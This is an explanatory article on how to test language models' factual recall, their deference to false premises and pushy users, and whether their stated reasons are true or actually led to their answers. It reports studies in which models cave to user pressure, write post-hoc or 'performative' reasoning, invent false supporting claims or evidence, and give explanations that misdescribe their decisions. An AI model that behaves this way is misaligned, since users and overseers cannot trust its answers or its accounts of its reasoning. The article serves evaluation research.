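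A response that begins "according to the information provided" is plainly deferring to the prompt. A response that doesn't mention its source is harder to interpret. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the source, and they acknowledge that this could hide deference without producing anything like belief. Separate tests are needed to find out whether a model's stated reasons reveal what led to its answer.

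### Pressure from the user

A user can also push a false answer over several turns. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) asked each question in two wordings and kept only the facts that a model got right in both. The user then contradicted the model, asserted a plausible wrong answer, insisted, and appealed to authority. Llama 3.2 3B got 313 of 1,500 questions right in both wordings, then adopted the false answer on 300 of those 313. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model adopted the false answer on 62 of the 67 questions it had got right in both wordings.

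Those rates are similar, but the models behaved very differently when Dutta and colleagues asked again in the same conversation. The DeepSeek model was right all 62 times, while Llama was right only 24 times out of 300. In a fresh conversation, Llama was right 267 times, so it could still recall most of the facts despite having given way under pressure.

The two follow-up questions differed in wording, so Dutta and colleagues ran a smaller comparison with the same final question. Llama got 16 of 46 right with the full conversation and 42 of 46 with a neutral conversation instead. It got only 23 right when the pressure was removed but the original question and correct answer remained, so the pressure can't be the only cause of the errors. No other model in that comparison showed a reliable benefit from the neutral conversation. Six larger models gave in to the pressure 87 times and were right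 in 79 of those cases when asked again in the same conversation. Dutta and colleagues also audited 690 of the questions and found only 457 fit to use, though a rerun on 300 audited questions gave similar overall results.

Models may also leave a false statement unchallenged when the user doesn't press them to accept it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, on false statements in five languages. Some prompts asked whether the statement was true, and others asked for study materials or academic papers related to it. Most of the models challenged the statement less often when asked for materials or papers. Across those requests, 65.3% of responses challenged it. A model that correctly rejects "Beijing is the capital of Japan" when asked if it is true might therefore recommend reading on the subject without correcting the claim.

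### Telling ignorance, failed retrieval and deference apart

A model that gives the wrong capital may lack the fact, may have it but fail to retrieve it from that wording, or may be following something in the prompt. The tester can tell these causes apart by asking again without any text that conflicts with the fact, and then changing the form of the question.

| Cause | No false claim in the prompt | False claim in the prompt |
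|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Wrong or declined in every form | Often repeats the claim, with no correct answer to override |
| Failed retrieval | Repeatedly right in some forms and wrong in others | Depends on the form |
| Deference | Right in the same form | Repeats or acts on the claim |

Making the same request without the false claim shows whether the model deferred to it. If the model answers "Ottawa" in a new conversation but "New York City" after the false claim, the claim changed the answer. If the model repeatedly answers correctly when the question is asked in another form, it knows the fact but failed to retrieve it from the original wording, provided that the other form is an open question and doesn't give the answer away.

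It is hardest to show that a model doesn't know a fact, since the tester may not have tried the prompt that works. Calderon and colleagues tried to match as closely as possible the conditions in which a model learned each fact. They gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer, about 100 words on average, and asked it to continue the text or answer a question at that point. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts. Yet without reasoning first, the models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts in all four direct and reversed questions. The Wikipedia text may have helped the models infer some answers, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a model could guess.

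*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that uses a smaller hint, supplying only the first piece of the answer and letting the model finish it. Starting the answer with "Can" might bring out Canberra in a model that had just named Sydney as Australia's capital. The test also supplies wrong openings of the same kind, to check that the model doesn't complete whatever it receives. For capitals, the hint may still give away too much, because few Australian cities begin with "Can" and a model could reach Canberra by elimination without having learned that it is the capital.

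## Testing whether the stated reasons agree with the model's own knowledge

A model that names the right capital however the question is worded may still give false reasons for its answer. This doesn't matter for many tests of recall, but people often read an explanation to decide whether to trust an answer. To find out whether the explanation is reliable, a tester has to grade it separately from the answer.

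### Right answers with false reasons

Suppose the gold answer for the Netherlands is Amsterdam, which the Dutch constitution names as the capital, although parliament sits in The Hague. An answer can be right or wrong, and so can the justification:

| | True justification | False justification |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "Amsterdam, because the constitution names it" | "Amsterdam, because parliament sits there" |
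| Wrong answer | "The Hague, because parliament sits there" | "The Hague, because it's the largest Dutch city" |

Grading against the gold answer marks both responses in the top row correct, so the score doesn't show that one of them gives a false reason. It marks both responses in the bottom row incorrect, although the reason in "The Hague, because parliament sits there" is true and suggests that the model defines "capital" differently from the answer key.

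False reasons behind right answers can be common, at least in small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analysed 10,734 pieces of written reasoning from three models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of correct answers came with reasoning that scored below the paper's cut-off for soundness. The model with the highest rate also tended to write more, which may have given it more chances to make a mistake.

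A longer justification is more likely to contain a false claim, even when each claim is equally reliable. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, a justification with two claims is entirely true about 90% of the time, and one with ten claims only about 60% of the time. A tester should therefore report the share of claims that are false as well as the share of responses that contain a false claim.

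### Checking one claim at a time

The following procedure keeps the answer, the truth of the reasons and the model's own view of them apart:

1. Ask for the capital alone and grade the answer.
2. In a new conversation, ask for the capital and the reasons, and grade the answer again.
3. Split the justification into single claims that make sense on their own, replacing words such as "it" with the name of the city.
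4. Check each claim against a reliable source.
5. Turn each claim into a question and put it to the same model in a fresh session.

The first step matters because asking for reasons can change the answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 60 graduate economics tasks to 38 models and found that asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six percentage points. If a model answers "Sydney" when asked for only an answer and "Canberra" when also asked for reasons, the reasons apply only to the second answer.

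Checking the source before seeing the model's replies stops those replies from influencing the verdict. The last step uses a fresh session so that the model cannot copy or defend what it has just written.

The results give two main rates:

false-claim rate = false claims / all claims checked

self-rejection rate = claims the model rejects when asked separately / all claims checked

A claim counts as rejected if the model contradicts it when asked about it separately. Abstentions and unclear replies should be counted separately. If there are none, factual consistency is 100% minus the self-rejection rate. Measuring the false-claim rate requires an outside source, but measuring the self-rejection rate requires only the model's claims and its separate answers.

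It makes sense to ask each question several times, as in any test of recall. If a model calls Canberra the largest Australian city in 30% of fresh sessions, the same claim in a justification is weak evidence that writing the justification caused the mistake.

### A correct answer about Canberra with four false claims

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, trained small models to write text to which a second model would assign high probability, then compared them with the standard versions. In one example, the standard version of Qwen2.5-0.5B answered "What is the capital of Australia?" with "The capital of Australia is Canberra."

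The version Gorbett and Shirazi had trained gave the same answer, then claimed that Canberra was the largest city in Australia, was on the northern coast and had a population of over 3 million. It also listed several institutions and praised the city's scenery, culture and technology. Gorbett and Shirazi include this response among their method's failures.

The table leaves out claims that no source could settle, such as whether Canberra has "rich culture". It also leaves out the answer itself and counts Parliament House once, though the model mentioned it twice. The claims come from the published reply. **The follow-up answers are invented for illustration**, because Gorbett and Shirazi didn't ask these questions.

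| Claim about Canberra | True? | Question in a fresh session | Invented answer | Claim rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest city in Australia | No, Sydney is | What is Australia's largest city? | Sydney | Yes |
| On the northern coast | No, it is inland in the south-east | Where in Australia is Canberra? | Inland, in the south-east | Yes |
| Over 3 million people | No, about half a million | What is Canberra's population? | About 3.5 million | No |
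| Has the Parliament building | Yes | In which city is Australia's Parliament House? | Canberra | No |
| Has the National Museum | Yes | In which city is the National Museum of Australia? | Canberra | No |
| Home to CSIRO, the national science agency | Yes | In which city is CSIRO's head office? | Melbourne | Yes |
| Has the Royal Botanic Garden | No, it is in Sydney | In which city is the Royal Botanic Garden? | Sydney | Yes |

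Four of the seven claims (57%) are false. In these invented answers, the model also rejects four claims, but it repeats the false population figure and rejects the true claim about CSIRO. A tester who relied on the model to check itself would miss one error and wrongly flag one true statement.

It therefore helps to report both how many false claims the model rejects (here three out of four) and how many true claims it rejects (here one out of three). With only the first figure, a model that rejected every claim would get a perfect score.

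The prompt didn't ask for reasons, so most of this reply is elaboration. Of the false statements, only the claim about Canberra's size might easily be read as a reason why it is the capital.

### False claims that snowball

The best-known study of models rejecting their own reasons is *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set was about whether a number was prime. The second was about whether any US senator had represented a particular state and attended a particular university. In the third, the models were given a list of 12 flights and had to say whether a traveller could get from one city to another.

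All the numbers were prime, and the right answer to every question in the other two sets was no. A model defending a wrong answer would therefore have to invent something specific, such as a factor, a senator's education or a flight, which the researchers could then ask about in a new session.

GPT-4 answered that 10,733 wasn't prime and gave as its reason that 10,733 = 3 × 3,577. That product is 10,731, and in a new session GPT-4 correctly answered that 10,733 isn't divisible by 3. Zhang and colleagues call this "snowballing" because the first mistake leads to others that the model could have avoided.

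On average across the three sets, ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and recognised 67% of its false supporting claims as false. GPT-4 got 83% wrong and recognised 87%. ChatGPT's recognition rate varied from 37% for prime numbers to 97% for flights. A control with true claims would make these figures easier to interpret, because every number in the first set was prime, and a model that always said "no" to questions about factors would have recognised every false claim in that set.

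### Why the answer might produce the reasons

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models commit to an answer too early. ChatGPT began 98% of its responses with "Yes" or "No", and GPT-4 began 96% that way. Finding out whether 10,733 is prime takes more steps than a model can carry out before writing its first word, so that word is sometimes wrong. After writing "No", the model continues naturally by naming a factor, even though none exists.

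Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions, to encourage the models to reason before answering, reduced GPT-4's wrong answers from 1,251 out of 1,500 to 58 and ChatGPT's from 902 to 141. When asked separately, GPT-4 still recognised the false claims behind 55 of its 58 remaining errors. Snowballing was therefore much rarer, but it still accounted for most of GPT-4's mistakes.

The result fits the explanation, but it doesn't isolate commitment as the cause, because reasoning first also gives the model more room to work out the answer. The prompt didn't help every model. In the 2024 version of the study, Llama-2-70B made 1,000 errors without it and 1,003 with it. Even with the prompt, ChatGPT and GPT-4 got more than half the questions wrong when each question combined three problems.

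Another possible explanation is that checking a claim is easier than producing a true one. *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (2024) found that FLAN-T5-11B wrote the least factual text of the models compared but was the best at checking facts. Such a model could reject many of its own claims even if it had never committed to an answer.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It altered small models' internal states to push them towards a different answer. In one example from the paper, the question stated that Mel had finished above Ada in a golf tournament. The altered model repeated this, then wrote that Ada had therefore finished above Mel, and used this reversal to support the answer it had been pushed towards. The commitment explanation predicts this result, although an altered model may not behave like an ordinary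 one.

### What later models do

The problem persisted when Zhang and colleagues repeated their test in March 2024 on the next versions of the same models. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in the original study, recognised 91% of its false supporting claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 93% of its own.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handled the same error in their own output and in text from someone else. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to catch. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this failure rate by 89.3% across 14 open models, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). A tester who asks "Are you sure?" in the same conversation therefore gets a different measurement from one who starts a new conversation.

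*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent match to the claim-by-claim procedure. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, 2,500 problems from a mathematics dataset. When its final answer was wrong, a larger model found the faulty step and decided whether it contradicted the earlier text or got a fact wrong. For factual errors, the larger model rewrote the fact as a separate question, which the small model answered without the surrounding reasoning.

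They repeated the analysis with a second judge to see whether the results would hold:

| Share of all problems | Judge: Qwen3-235B | Judge: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Step contradicts earlier text | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| Fact wrong in the reasoning and when asked alone | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Fact wrong in the reasoning but right when asked alone | 22.8% | 21.0% |

With the first judge, 68% of the wrong answers came from errors on facts that the model got right when asked about them alone, compared with 59% with the second judge. These results suggest that the model usually had the fact it needed. But the judges may have disagreed about individual problems despite the similar totals, and either could have made mistakes in finding the faulty step or rewriting it.

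Hu and colleagues then trained the model to prefer steps that agreed with its other attempts at the same problem. Errors on facts the model got right when asked about them separately fell from 22.8% of problems to 16.9%, while errors on facts it also got wrong separately fell only from 3.8% to 3.2%. We would expect this if the training mostly helped the model use what it already knew.

Newer reasoning models can still commit to an answer early in their reasoning, even though writing at length before they answer should keep them from committing with the first word. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive picture puzzles and found that a wrong belief from the first steps usually lasted until the end. In 58 attempts, the models worked out all or most of the correct solution and found some support for it, but in 36 of them they kept the wrong belief. They often invented evidence to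 defend it. Misreading a picture differs from failing to recall a capital, so the rate may be very different for short factual questions.

A reasoning model's final answer can also contradict the reasoning before it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, calls this failure "think–answer mismatch". The tester should therefore record whether each claim comes from the reasoning or from the final explanation. It also helps to mark claims that the model later takes back. For example, in "Canberra is on the coast. No, it's inland", the model corrects its own false statement.

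*PHRBench* (2026) makes a similar distinction for false statements in the prompt. It sorts the responses of 18 models by whether they accept the statement, avoid it or correct it, because all three can lead to the right answer. False statements lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average compared with true ones. Responses that both corrected the false statement and reached the right answer were fairly rare.

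### Being right for the wrong reason on purpose

A tester can also ask a model to write a bad justification and then check whether the model identifies it as bad. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) includes this as one of 12 tests of whether models judge their own output by the standard they used to produce it. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and heart attacks.

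In the "right for wrong reason" test, the model has to answer a question correctly but give a false explanation, without hinting that it is false. The example in the prompt is that 2 + 2 is 4 because adding two and two gives five. In a separate request, the same model is shown the question and response and asked whether the answer is right but the reasoning wrong. A "yes" counts as agreement.

Mancoridis and Hitzig adjusted the scores for chance:

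adjusted score = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

For a yes-or-no test, chance is 50%, so an adjusted score of 0 means 50% agreement and a score of 1 means 100%. The average on this test was 0.58, or 79% agreement. GPT-4o scored 1.00, Gemini 3 Pro 0.90 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.24. GPT-5 scored −0.05, about the level of chance. The margins of error are wide because there were few questions per model.

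A low score could mean either that GPT-5 wrote false explanations and failed to notice they were false, or that its explanations were true after all and it judged them correctly. The score doesn't show which happened, because nobody checked the explanations against an outside source. The researchers left out cases where a model refused to write a false explanation.

High scores are also ambiguous, because "yes" always counts as agreement and a model that said yes to everything would score 1.00. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they need to separate a habit of saying yes from real consistency.

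The same habit might help explain their most surprising result, that models with higher consistency scores also repeated more medical mistakes from a doctor-checked set, even after allowing for the models' medical knowledge. The link appeared when comparing models but not when comparing concepts within one model, and there were only ten models. The result is still a good reason not to treat a model's consistency as a sign that it is right.

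Models did worst when they had to give a correct answer with an incomplete reason. The average adjusted score was −0.08, or 46% agreement. Deciding whether an explanation leaves out something important may be harder than spotting a false statement.

Mancoridis and Hitzig left out capitals because they wanted reusable concepts, not single facts such as which tribe Crazy Horse led. A tester could adapt their method by writing the reasons by hand, making half true, such as "Canberra, where Parliament sits", and half false, such as "Canberra, the largest city". The tester would then know the right verdict for each reason, and it would be "yes" only half the time.

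### True reasons that don't explain the answer

Suppose a model says Canberra is the capital of Australia because it has the National Museum of Australia. The museum is in Canberra, and the model would probably say so in a fresh session, so this reason passes both checks, even though having a national museum doesn't make a city the capital.

Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2025), in *CLEAR-3K*, tested whether models notice this difference. They collected 3,008 pairs of statements from school materials, each with an assertion and a possible reason. The pairs fall into four groups:

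- both statements are true, and the reason explains the assertion (1,177 pairs)
- both are true, but the reason doesn't explain the assertion (718)
- the assertion is true and the reason false (616)
- the assertion is false and the reason true (497)

One pair in the second group is "the cerebellum coordinates movement" and "the medulla controls coughing." Both facts are about the brain, but neither explains the other.

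They asked 21 open models whether the reason explained the assertion. The table shows how often four of them answered correctly.

| Model | Both true, reason explains | Both true, reason doesn't explain | One statement false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12% | 87% | 93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 76% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 66% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 36% | 67% |

The smallest Llama model rejected nearly everything, while several larger models accepted reasons too often. Qwen2.5-72B accepted about a third of the true but irrelevant reasons. All four models were better at rejecting pairs with a false statement than at rejecting those reasons.

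Liu and colleagues conclude that models mistake similar meaning for explanation, but their evidence is fairly weak. Some of the reasons they tested were true but did not explain the assertion. Those that Qwen3-14B wrongly accepted had an average similarity to the assertion of 0.58, compared with 0.55 for those it correctly rejected. This difference is small compared with the variation within each group, and something else that correlates with similarity may have misled the model.

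The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so stronger ones may do better. Still, a tester who wants a model to judge whether reasons support an answer should first try it on reasons that are true but irrelevant. These are easy to write for questions about capitals, since almost any fact about the city will do.

### Where the claim-by-claim check can go wrong

The false-claim rate depends on how the tester splits a justification into claims. The earlier example "The government moved there from Sydney in 1927" has the right year but the wrong city, so its rate is 100% if it counts as one claim and 50% if the date and city are counted separately. Two models' rates are comparable only if the tester splits their responses by the same rules. A careless split can also turn a true statement into a false claim, for example by taking "Sydney is the capital" from "Many people think Sydney is the capital".

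The follow-up question may also fail to test the claim it is meant to check. In one example that Zhang and colleagues count as a success, GPT-4 said that Senator John P. Hale graduated from Bowdoin College and later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School. Asked whether the University of Pennsylvania was his alma mater, GPT-4 replied that his alma mater was Bowdoin. That reply repeats part of the original response and doesn't clearly reject the claim about law school. The invented CSIRO question in the Canberra table has a similar fault, because an organisation can have a home in one city and its head office in another.

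A tester may also want to try two wordings before counting a claim as rejected. An open question such as "What is Australia's largest city?" avoids a bias towards yes or no. "Is Canberra Australia's largest city?" is closer to the original claim, but the tester should also ask about Sydney to check for that bias.

A model can also repeat the same mistake. GPT-4 generated the false claim that Senator Willis Smith of North Carolina had attended Dartmouth College, and confirmed it in a new session. The claim is factually consistent because the two answers agree, so the procedure needs an outside source to detect the error.

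The hardest problem with capitals is that recalling one often involves no reasons. Canberra became Australia's capital because Sydney and Melbourne were rivals and the constitution required a capital in New South Wales at least 100 miles from Sydney. But a person or a model can know that Canberra is the capital without knowing any of this history. If the prompt requires reasons, the model may give facts about the city instead. Any false claims among them are still errors, but they don't show that the model was unsure of the capital.

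Questions that require an intermediate step suit this test better because the model can give that step as its reason. For example, a model might say that the capital of the state containing Birmingham is Montgomery because Birmingham is in Alabama. The tester can check that reason on a map and ask the model separately which state Birmingham is in. If the model answers "Alabama", its reason agrees with what it recalls, though it may still have reached Montgomery some other way.

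## Testing whether the stated reasons led to the answer

A model asked for the capital of the state containing Birmingham may answer Montgomery by linking the two cities directly, perhaps because they often appeared together in its training text. To find out whether it used the fact that Birmingham is in Alabama, the tester has to change something, such as the reasoning, the question or the activity inside the model, and see how this affects the answer.

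### Reasons written after the answer

A model that answers before explaining already has its answer in the text when it starts the explanation. Its training text also contained many explanations of why cities became capitals, so it can write a convincing one regardless of how it produced the answer.

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages and genders, then told them the right matches and asked what had led to their choices. DeepSeek V4 used the word "stereotype" or a closely related word in 68 of 114 explanations, yet it was the least accurate and most confident of the six when it saw the answers without any context. It explained its choices after learning the writers' ages, so it could have worked backwards from those ages.

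When a model recalls a capital directly, the only faithful justification would be "I recalled it". Faithfulness tests are therefore more informative when the question has an intermediate step, as the Birmingham question does, or when the model must choose between definitions of "capital".

### Cutting the reasoning short

The simplest test is to interrupt the reasoning and make the model answer. If it answers "Montgomery" before writing any reasoning, it didn't need the written step about Alabama.

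Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence of a model's reasoning. They used multiple-choice questions, mathematics, and tasks in which the model had to write a search query or pick a tool. Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of cases. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average.

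A model's top answer can stay the same while its probability rises. A model might give Montgomery a slightly higher probability than any other answer at first, and a probability close to 1 after writing "Alabama". A test that records only the top answer would miss this change. Some of the early answers were also unstable. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the models switched to another answer and soon switched back about three times per question.

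The type of question makes a large difference. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They tried to predict the final answer at each stage of the reasoning. To do this, they made the model answer immediately, trained a small classifier called a probe to read the answer from the model's internal activity, and showed the text so far to another language model.

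On MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mostly need recall, forced answers and the probe predicted the final answer well before the other language model could find it in the text. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative" because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

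The mismatch score compares how fast the probe and the outside reader improved as the reasoning went on, with 0 meaning they improved at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The gap was smaller for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 on recall and 0.227 on science. Part of the mismatch may come from the reader's instructions, which allowed it to withhold a prediction until the text pointed to an answer.

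Performative reasoning is probably common on questions about capitals, since strong models recall them easily. But apparent second thoughts aren't always performative. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot.

### Editing a step

A tester can also change a step in the model's reasoning and let the model continue. In the Birmingham example, the tester could replace "Alabama" with "Georgia". If the model then answers "Atlanta", its answer follows the written step. If it still answers "Montgomery", it either reached the answer another way or noticed the error. Even an answer of "Atlanta" shows only that the model uses the step when it is there, since the same model might answer "Montgomery" without writing any steps.

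Sometimes a model's final answer doesn't follow from its reasoning even when nobody has edited the reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined what happens when a user pressures a reasoning model to change a correct answer. When Qwen3-32B first gave in, its reasoning was often still correct, so anyone who read only the reasoning in those cases would have expected the right answer. This happened in 50.7% and 50.0% of cases on two sets of questions, 55.1% on questions with short written answers, and 32% on school mathematics problems, where the answer is usually the last step of the calculation.

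### From Athens to Thessaloniki

The most relevant experiment for capitals, in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, changed only the first word of the reasoning. It used small "distilled" models, trained to imitate the output of larger DeepSeek models. Reasoning that started with "Okay" or "Alright" was usually long, with checks and second thoughts, while reasoning that started with "To" was short and direct.

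On questions about capitals, the models did better with short reasoning but tended to write long reasoning by default. The paper plots these accuracies without stating the percentages. On addition in base 7, where numbers use only the digits 0 to 6, prefixes such as "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%. On four sets of mathematics problems, the choice of prefix changed accuracy by up to 20% and response length by a factor of up to 5.8. Longer reasoning therefore helped on calculations but hurt on facts that the models could mostly recall directly.

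The trace in which DS-Qwen-1.5B answered "Thessaloniki" for Greece shows how this can happen. Near the start, the model wrote that it remembered Athens was the capital. It then wrote that Thessaloniki might be "another capital", and placed that city first in the south of Greece and later in the north. Finally, it called Thessaloniki the capital of a nonexistent island named Thessalonica, and said the capital would be in the south because the island was.

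The word "Okay" contains no information about Greece, so the text that followed it presumably influenced the answer. One pair of traces would be weak evidence, because sampling is partly random and the same opening could produce "Athens" next time. But accuracy was lower across the whole set of capitals, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The experiment doesn't show whether the stated reasons led to the answer, because changing the first word changed the length, the tone and every claim that followed. The model wrote that the capital was "actually Thessaloniki" before it mentioned the island, so the island was probably a justification for an answer the model was already likely to give. To check, a tester could make the model answer many times after each sentence and find where "Thessaloniki" becomes more common than "Athens". Deleting the sentences around that point, one at a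 time, would then show which of them affected the answer.

*Reasoning modes*, a blog post about the same research, includes a similar trace about the capital of Vietnam. The model wrote that it wasn't sure of the answer and that the capital probably wasn't a big city like Hanoi, then corrected itself and chose Hanoi. The post warns that training can teach a model the form of reasoning without the substance. If this model always answered "Hanoi" when it had to answer immediately, its written doubts would poorly describe what it could recall.

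### Comparing real reasons with filler

When a model does worse without its reasoning, part of the drop can come from losing the extra text, whatever that text contained. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more computation before it answers. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the stated reasons helped.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stated reasons led to the answer by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On SimpleQA Verified, the model got 20.6% right with reasoning turned off, 26.2% with the filler, and 27.9% with ordinary reasoning, so the filler produced most of the gain. Writing the phrase only once helped less, which suggests that length mattered, but beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler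 made the results worse.

The content of the reasoning also mattered. When the researchers sampled many answers to each question and checked whether any was right, filler never fully matched real reasoning. They also extracted the facts the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave it the rest with reasoning turned off. These facts helped more than filler of similar length. For example, without reasoning, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal, and with filler it named the seventh, but it answered correctly when given its own list of the earlier kings.

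This fits the argument by Calderon and colleagues that reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored. It also means a reason can contribute to an answer without being a logical step towards it. For example, listing the names of nine kings seems to make the tenth king's name easier to recall, even though the list doesn't prove who he was.

False facts in a model's reasoning may make a correct answer less likely. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of responses were correct when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions might cause both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared responses to the same question and still found a gap, though a smaller one.

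This may explain why reasoning helped on SimpleQA Verified but hurt on capitals. Writing more text does little to help a model that can already recall a capital, and a small model is likely to add false statements as it writes. But the two experiments used very different models, so question difficulty may be only part of the reason.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

An explanation that reflects the criteria a model actually uses should help people predict its answers to similar questions. Suppose a model gives Amsterdam as the capital of the Netherlands "because the constitution names it". If the model uses that criterion, it should also give Sucre, not La Paz, as the capital of Bolivia, because Bolivia's constitution names Sucre.

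Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measurement. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no decisions and explain them, for example on whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer about a similar case, first without its explanation and then with it. The cases came from real data and differed in at most two details, such as age or blood pressure. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

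gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

Any sensible explanation of heart disease might help with such predictions, so Mayne and colleagues also tried explanations written by other models that had made the same decision. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger. A model's own explanations therefore seem to contain some information specific to how that model decides.

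About 5% to 15% of individual explanations were still "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

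The method needs some care with questions about capitals. If the altered question is about the state containing Mobile instead of Birmingham, a predictor can answer from its own knowledge of geography, so the explanation doesn't help. Questions like the one about Bolivia work better because the right prediction depends on the rule the model uses. Even then, a model might recall "Amsterdam" and "La Paz" separately without applying any rule, and its stated rule would predict the wrong answer.

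### Asking the model what would change its answer

A model can also explain its answer by saying what would have changed it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to label a text, for example a film review as positive or negative, and then to make the smallest edit that would change the label. The model then labelled the edited text. If the label changed, the researchers counted the explanation as faithful.

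Larger models did much better. The correlation between size and the rate of changed labels was 0.87, and each doubling in size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points in that rate. Asking a model to identify the most important words first made its edits smaller and closer to what people considered important, but the labels also changed less often, so the explanations fit the model's behaviour less well.

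Mayne and colleagues found a less consistent trend. Gains rose with size among the open Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, but not clearly among the commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kalyvas and colleagues tested only open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so their result may not extend to the strongest models.

The two studies also measure different abilities. Changing "dull" to "gripping" may make a negative review positive to any competent reader. A larger model could succeed at this because it writes better edits, even if "dull" had little effect on the label the model first gave.

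### Whether these tests suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that current tests of faithfulness don't suit explanations that language models write about themselves. Theirs is an opinion paper, and it makes three main objections to tests that alter the input:

- A model can give different answers to the same question, so a changed answer may be due to chance.
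- Small changes in wording or punctuation can change an answer for reasons unrelated to the explanation.
- A model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training, so removing the supposedly important words may have no effect.

The last objection is the most serious for closed-book questions, because the model has to answer them from memory. For example, "What is the capital of Australia?" contains hardly any evidence to remove, and deleting "Australia" would make the question unanswerable.

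The objections are less damaging to the work of Mayne and colleagues. They collected only one answer per question, so some apparent failures may be random. But randomness makes answers harder to predict both with and without an explanation, so it can't easily account for predictions improving when an explanation is added. The result also held when the researchers varied the prompts. Herrewijnen and colleagues deliberately leave this kind of prediction test out of their discussion.

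They also argue that models have no access to the processes that produce their answers. That seems too strong, because a model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models. But they are right that testers should repeat each question and measure how much the answer varies with harmless changes in wording before drawing conclusions from a changed answer. For the Birmingham question, a tester might add a comma or rephrase the reasoning before replacing "Alabama" with "Georgia".

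### From Dallas to Austin inside the model

The most direct evidence comes from examining the model's internal computations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first worked out "Texas" or had memorised the link between Dallas and Austin.

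Researchers built a simplified copy of the model whose internal activity they could break down into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced which others. When the question was about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" more likely.

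A pattern in a simplified copy of a model might not exist in the original, so Lindsey and colleagues checked for it by altering the original model's activity. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

In the most convincing test, the researchers first found the features for California by using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

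If the model had explained its answer by saying that Dallas is in Texas, it would have described a step it really used. But that explanation would have been incomplete, because the researchers also found direct links from Dallas to Austin, which the model used at the same time as the two-step route through Texas.

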